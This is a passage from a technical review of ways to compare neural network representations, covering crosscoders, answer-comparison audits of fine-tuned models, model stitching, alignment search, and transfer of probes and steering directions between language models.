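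The cosines of 1 are no more informative, because the crosscoder forces each designated feature to use the same vector in both models. This constraint makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, but not for models with unrelated coordinates. In the example, a designated entry for F has to approximate both (1, 0) and (0, 1) with one vector. The best choice is their midpoint, (½, ½), which leaves half of each vector's squared length unexplained.

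The same compromise could produce the cosines near −1, which a random rotation in many dimensions would almost never produce. After the crosscoder has used (½, ½) for F, the remainders are

first model: (1, 0) − (½, ½) = (½, −½)

second model: (0, 1) − (½, ½) = (−½, ½)

These are exactly opposite. A second, undesignated entry with these two vectors would complete both reconstructions. Its vectors would have a cosine of −1, but they would be equally long, so its relative norm would be 0.5 and it would count as shared. The same happens with any two directions of equal length, because the halfway vector leaves equal and opposite remainders. Nobody has checked whether this explains the features that Chaudhari and colleagues found. One could check by looking for designated entries that are active on the same tokens as the entries with opposite vectors.

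#### What alignment would settle

Chaudhari and colleagues could test their interpretation without training another crosscoder. They could fit a Procrustes rotation to the two models' activations on some of the text, apply it to the dense model's decoder vectors, and recompute the cosines. Recomputing them again with the feature pairs shuffled would give the chance level. If the cosines of the undesignated shared features rose towards 1, the earlier values near zero would have come from the models' different coordinates, and most of the sharing would be real.

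Cosines that stayed low would be harder to interpret. The crosscoder might have paired unrelated features, or the models might store the same features with different angles between them, like the two pentagons that no rotation can align. The cosines could also be low for rare features because the rotation was fitted mainly to strong, frequent ones. Even high cosines would not show that the two models use the features for the same purpose.

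Aligning the activations before training would help with designated features, because a single vector could then fit both models. An ordinary crosscoder doesn't need this alignment. Alignment also wouldn't remove the bias towards shared features, so Chaudhari and colleagues' conclusion may still be correct even though their cosines don't support it.

Some comparisons avoid the coordinates altogether. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of language models that write by gradually filling in hidden words, does this for models of different widths. It multiplies each decoder vector by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every token. This gives each feature a list of token scores, which the study compares over the roughly 42,000 tokens that both vocabularies contain. Rotating a model's coordinates also rotates this matrix, so the scores stay the same. The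 method suits late layers best, because features in the middle of a network may have no direct connection to particular output words. For two models of equal width, the study compares the decoder vectors directly, but equal width does not give separately trained models the same coordinates.

Another test is whether each model's activation alone would make a feature active. For the same piece of text, Ognev and colleagues used the activations of each of their four models separately to find the 128 strongest features in the shared dictionary. On average, 59 of these features were the same for all four models. However, they had trained their dictionary to work with one model at a time, and a standard crosscoder might give unreliable results in this test.

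### Comparing the answers instead

An auditor may be able to compare two models without looking inside them, by collecting answers from both and asking a third language model how they differ. Kempf and colleagues tested this approach on two fine-tuned models with planted traits and on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They collected answers to 1,000 real user prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash list the differences between each pair of answers. They then grouped similar differences and summarised each group as a hypothesis.

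The researchers compared this method with one based on a sparse autoencoder. That method also used only the answers. They ran a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, on the answers and looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

A judge then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. In the table, frequency is the share of prompts where the judge saw the described difference, and accuracy is the share of those prompts where the difference pointed to the predicted model.

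| Difference found | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice, after training on risky financial advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
| Harmful or overconfident advice, same model | Sparse autoencoder | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Shorter answers, same model | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| More tables in the newer Gemini | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| More table symbols in the newer Gemini | Sparse autoencoder | 95.7% | 9.2% |

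The two methods were about equally accurate for the fine-tuned models. For Gemini, the sparse autoencoder's hypotheses were more accurate on average, at 72.3 percent against 63.4 percent for the language model's. The language model described behaviour more directly, while the sparse autoencoder often picked out particular words or symbols. Both also found real changes that nobody had documented, such as a rise in the share of Gemini's answers with tables from 0.7 to 13.9 percent.

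These results show that an auditor can learn a lot with little computing, but not that comparing answers works as well as a crosscoder, because neither method examined the activations of the models under comparison. Jiralerspong and Bricken's approach needed three high-end graphics processors for about a day to collect the activations, another day on one processor to train each crosscoder, and about 500,000 requests to Claude to interpret the features of each pair. Their main findings also appear in the models' answers, at least when someone asks about Tiananmen Square or requests song lyrics.

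The case for examining a model's internals is stronger when nobody knows which prompts would reveal a difference. One of Kempf and colleagues' models had learned to assume that the user is a woman, and neither method discovered this. The model showed the trait when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal it. Even on those, the judges found the assumption in fewer than 7 percent of answers, with no significant difference from the original model. A crosscoder might find such a trait if the text it processes activates the relevant feature, even when the model's answers do not reveal it. Kempf and colleagues think it plausible that access to the internals would have helped, but they did not test this.

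## Joining two networks: whether a working connection proves a match

Jiralerspong and Bricken steered Qwen with features matched to Llama's, which tested what the features do as well as when they are active. Stitching applies a similar test to a whole layer. Researchers feed one network's activations into the later layers of another and check whether the combination still works. If it does, they often conclude that the two networks represent similar information.

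### Two ways to train the connection

The network that supplies the early layers is the sender, and the one that supplies the later layers is the receiver. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a layer in each network. Keep the sender's layers up to that point and the receiver's layers after it, and freeze their weights.
2. Insert a small trainable map, the stitch, between them. It is usually a linear map with a shift, applied in the same way at every position of an image or every token of a text.
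3. Train only the stitch.
4. Compare the accuracy of the joined network with the receiver's own.

Researchers can train the stitch towards two different goals. Task training adjusts it until the joined network gives the correct labels. Activation matching ignores the labels and minimises the sum, over all inputs x, of

‖T(f(x)) − g(x)‖²

where f(x) is the sender's activation, g(x) is the receiver's own activation at the chosen layer, and T is the stitch.

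An invented example shows how both can go wrong. The receiver distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. The first number in its activation is 1 when the digit is 0 and −1 when the digit is 1, and the second measures how far the digit slants. Its later layers output "0" whenever the first number is positive. The sender has learned to detect only colour, and its activation is 1 for red and −1 for green. In the training images, every 0 is red, every 1 is green, and both digits slant left as often as right.

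| Image | Receiver's own activation | Stitch after task training | Stitch after activation matching | Answer of either joined network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0, slanting right | (1, 0.5) | (20, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Green 1, slanting left | (−1, −0.5) | (−20, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Red 1, upright, not in the training images | (−1, 0) | (20, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 (wrong) |

Both joined networks classify every training image correctly, although the sender has no information about shape. Task training rewards confident answers, so it can produce activations far outside the receiver's normal range. Activation matching avoids that, but it still substitutes colour for shape because the two always coincide in the training images. Detecting this error requires an image in which they don't coincide.

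### Networks that use different information

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) ran a similar experiment with ResNet-18 networks and digits on coloured backgrounds. The receiver had learned to classify digits whose background colours were random, so it had to use shape. One sender had learned to classify the colours and ignore the digits. They trained the stitch on the task, using images in which each digit always had the same background colour. At all five layers they tried, the joined network was more accurate than the receiver alone.

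The colour network might have passed on information about shape that it did not use itself. To rule this out, the researchers used a sender trained on plain coloured images, and trained and tested the stitch on the same kind of image. Accuracy was 100 percent at every layer, compared with 99.0 percent for the receiver on the greyscale digits it had learned. The coloured images contained no digits, so no information about digits could have passed through the stitch.

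They even replaced the sender with noise. They drew one random vector for each category, made many noisy copies of it, and trained a stitch to connect the copies to a real network. The table includes this test on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It also includes a network that recognises ten birds by their songs and one trained on "stylised" photographs whose altered textures make it rely more on shape.

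| Sender and receiver | Joined before block 3 | Joined before block 5 | Joined before the final layer | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet network | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| Photograph network into birdsong network | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Stylised-image network into ImageNet network | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

Success just before the final layer is unsurprising because that layer is linear. The stitch and the final layer together form a linear classifier, and training the stitch can generally turn them into any linear classifier the task requires, so the receiver contributes almost nothing. The noise result at block 3 is more informative because several of the receiver's nonlinear layers still follow the stitch.

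Smith and colleagues think that stitching works largely because the sender's activations form a separate cluster for each category, regardless of what information produced the clusters. When they made the noise clusters overlap, accuracy fell. They also joined a digit network to itself and trained the stitch so that the network labeled each digit as the next one, such as a 7 as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers. The experiment resembles the test suggested above for the shared response model, in which one network's cats are paired with another's trucks. Since a stitch can connect categories that don't correspond, a working stitch is weak evidence of a match.

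The noise and birdsong experiments go beyond the usual use of stitching because they train the stitch on a task that the receiver never learned. The coloured digits are a fairer test, since both networks could already solve the stitch's training task. However, the researchers designed those images so that the two cues always coincided, and it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary data.

### Layers with too many partners

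Stitching can match the wrong layers even when both networks have learned the same task from the same images. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and joined all 256 ordered pairs at every combination of blocks. A layer from the sending network worked with almost every layer of the receiving network at the same relative depth or earlier, with accuracy near 90 percent. They had expected each layer to work well only with its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours. Networks with random weights mostly gave low accuracy, so the stitches could not solve the task by themselves.

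The researchers offered two explanations. A late layer may still contain all the information the receiver needs, which could be as little as the image's category. Or the stitch may build activations unlike the receiver's own that still lead to the right answer. The stitched activations were usually farther from the receiver's own than those produced by stitches trained to match activations, but not by enough to settle the question.

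In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found stronger evidence for the second explanation. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with networks of the same type differing only in their starting weights. They then tested how often each method rated the correct layer as the most similar. Within a single network, the correct match for a layer is the layer itself.

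| Method | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Two ResNets | Two transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Task training, accuracy of joined network | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation matching, accuracy of joined network | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Activation matching, remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

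When stitches were trained on the task, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. This happened even though each stitch started from the activation-matching solution, so a layer stitched to itself began with a perfect map and training moved the stitch away from it.

To check the stitches' output, the researchers trained a detector for each layer to separate the receiver's normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detector distinguished the output of task-trained stitches from normal activations almost perfectly, even though the joined networks were usually very accurate. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts. Stitches made by activation matching produced activations that looked normal whenever the joined network worked well.

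Balogh and Jelasity still consider task training useful as evidence against similarity, since two layers that fail such a lenient test are unlikely to match. But a failure may also mean that training did not find a suitable map. The clustered noise failed in the first two blocks of the ImageNet network after only 20 passes through the data, and Smith and colleagues suspect that longer training might have succeeded.

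*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the quantity on which CKA is based, can bound the error of a joined network. Networks with similar representations should therefore be easy to join, but the noise experiments show that networks can also be easy to join without having similar representations. The paper also suggests joining a random network to the receiver to measure how much the stitch learns by itself, a control that Hernandez and colleagues had already used.

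### Swapping one piece of information

A stitch replaces the receiver's whole activation, so it only has to find one activation that works for each answer. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, replaces only part of the activation. The method learns a rotation for each network that gathers the information affecting its behaviour into the first k numbers. To make a swap from network A to network B, it takes those k numbers from A and the remaining ones from B, then rotates the result back into B's coordinates:

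h′ = Q_Bᵀ (first k entries of Q_A h_A, remaining entries of Q_B h_B)

Here h_A and h_B are the activations, and Q_A and Q_B are the rotations. (The full method also rescales each network's activations.) Training adjusts the rotations until B behaves as predicted after the swap. It includes swaps in both directions and between two inputs to the same network, which discourage the method from putting irrelevant information into the first k numbers. The score is the share of correct predictions on held-out swaps in the worse-performing direction.

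In the main tests, small networks received between 1 and 20 items and had to produce as many response tokens. If a network that has received three items is given the count from one that has received seven, it should produce seven response tokens. Such swaps worked well with k as small as 4 between recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one token to the next. An ordinary stitch was nearly perfect even when it passed on only two dimensions. Grant's explanation is that a stitch can use parts of the sender's activation that do not affect the sender's own behaviour, and can ignore normal variation in the receiver. The stricter test depends on keeping k small, because swapping the whole activation is equivalent to stitching.

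The method also exposed a match that was probably false. CKA indicated considerable similarity between the hidden states of a recurrent network and a transformer trained on the counting task, but swaps between them mostly failed. Earlier work had shown that such transformers recount the items at every step instead of storing a running total, so changing the activation at one position does not reliably change the count. Swaps also worked less well between networks trained to reproduce the count and networks trained to round it, although within each kind of network, the internal count could be swapped from one input to another.

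#### Toxic and nontoxic versions of a language model

Grant also applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Copies of the model had been fine-tuned on either toxic or nontoxic text, with three training runs for each. Each copy continued 1,000 short prompts. The swaps transferred information from one copy to another at every token up to a chosen point, after which the second copy was supposed to continue the first one's text.

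Swaps between two toxic models gave more correct token predictions than swaps between a toxic and a nontoxic model. But swaps between two nontoxic models were not significantly better than the mixed ones. A close match with a known toxic model might therefore be a warning sign, but a match with a nontoxic model would not show that a new model is safe. The score for toxic models would also rise if they wrote more predictable text. Swapping in activations from unrelated texts would help control for this by showing how many tokens the method gets right without any useful transfer.

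### Testing what each network ignores

Another way to tell networks apart is to ask which differences between inputs they ignore. The colour network in the example gives the same activation for a red 0 and a red 1, but the digit network does not. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, use this to train a stricter stitch:

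1. For each training image, start with random noise and adjust it until the sender's activation is almost the same as for the original image.
2. Train the stitch on the adjusted images to reproduce the receiver's own response to them.
3. Test the joined network on ordinary images, and measure how often its predictions agree with the receiver's.

In the example, the adjusted version of a red 0 could be a red 1. The sender's activation is the same for both, but the receiver's response to the red 1 is "1". The stitch would therefore be trained to turn red into "1" in some cases and "0" in others, so it could not learn a reliable rule.

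The researchers joined several ResNet-18 senders to one receiver trained on CIFAR-10. One sender had learned to rely on coloured pixels added to reveal each image's category. With ordinary stitching, even this sender seemed highly similar to the receiver in deep layers, whether the researchers trained the stitch on the correct labels, on the receiver's outputs or on its activations. Matching activations therefore does not solve the problem of coinciding cues. With the adjusted images, agreement quickly fell to chance when the stitch was trained on the receiver's outputs or activations. Training on the original labels still gave a false match because it never used the receiver's response to the adjusted images.

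Ordinary stitching had suggested that standard networks were similar to robust ones, which are trained to withstand tiny input changes designed to cause errors. Using the stricter test, Athanasiadis and colleagues found less agreement between standard and robust networks, and the most agreement between two robust networks.

Agreement under the stricter test also fell somewhat for networks that differed from the receiver only in their starting weights, so a low score needs to be compared with the score for two such networks. The adjusted images may look nothing like photographs, so networks that disagree about them may still treat ordinary images alike. The study covers only image classifiers, and applying the method to text would be harder because a word cannot be changed gradually into another.

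### Moving probes and steering directions between language models

Researchers often use a connecting map to transfer individual directions between language models. For example, they can transfer a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property such as a text's topic from a model's activations. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained linear maps with a constant shift between smaller and larger models of the same family. They trained the maps to match activations, with a penalty that encouraged the map from one model to the other and the map back to undo each other. They then joined the models and measured next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

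| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

For GPT-2, the small model's activations work almost as well in the larger model as in the small model itself. The match is much weaker for Gemma, where using the small model's activations raises the large model's loss by 0.92. This means that the typical probability the large model gives to the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.5.

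Chen and colleagues also mapped one model's activations into the other's space and back, and found that the small models lost less than 1 percent of their performance. This does not show that the models match, because a random rotation followed by its inverse would also return every activation unchanged, and the training explicitly rewarded maps that undo each other.

On average over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on activations mapped from Pythia-160M as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself. Steering results were more mixed. Some transferred directions for making Gemma answer in a particular European language worked nearly as well as directions found in the receiving model, while others hardly worked at all. Directions for more common languages tended to transfer better, and directions for following formatting instructions transferred less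 well than those for languages.

For a probe to transfer, the map only has to preserve some information that separates the two categories. Transferring a steering direction is a stricter test of a match, because the direction must also affect the receiving model's later layers in the right way.

Even a feature that keeps its function may gain another. In GPT-2 small, one feature switches off an attention head, a component that draws information from earlier tokens. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, it still switched off a head, but it also had the opposite effect of activating attention, and the researchers could not explain why.

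Transfer extends to large models. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) used linear maps fitted only on harmless inputs to move directions associated with unsafe tool use from smaller models to larger ones in the same family, which had up to 70 billion parameters.

### Errors that an intervention can miss

Interventions are best at exposing false matches between features that are active together but do different things. For example, a crosscoder might pair a feature that causes refusals in the old model with one that the new model's later layers ignore, and their activity may correlate perfectly. But adding the second feature to the new model's activations would have no effect, which would show that the match is false.

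Steering tests what a feature causes, but not what makes it active. Suppose the old model's refusal feature responds to dangerous requests, while the new model's responds only to certain words common in such requests. Adding either feature would make its model refuse, so steering would wrongly confirm the match. But the new model might comply with a dangerous request that avoids those words. To find this error, an auditor would need prompts that separate danger from wording, such as dangerous requests without those words and harmless requests with them.

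An intervention also provides no evidence about behaviour that the auditor does not measure. For example, a swap may transfer a count correctly but leave a different feature unmatched.

An intervention can also fail when both models have the feature, as may have happened with Llama's feature for floating islands. The map between the models may be poor, or another feature in the receiving model may compensate for the change. Before concluding that a feature has no counterpart, an auditor should check that the same procedure can transfer a feature that both models are known to share.

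Finally, an intervention may succeed only because it pushes the model into an abnormal state. Both strong steering and a stitch trained on the task can do this. Detectors like those of Balogh and Jelasity could check whether the altered activations still resemble ones the model produces by itself.
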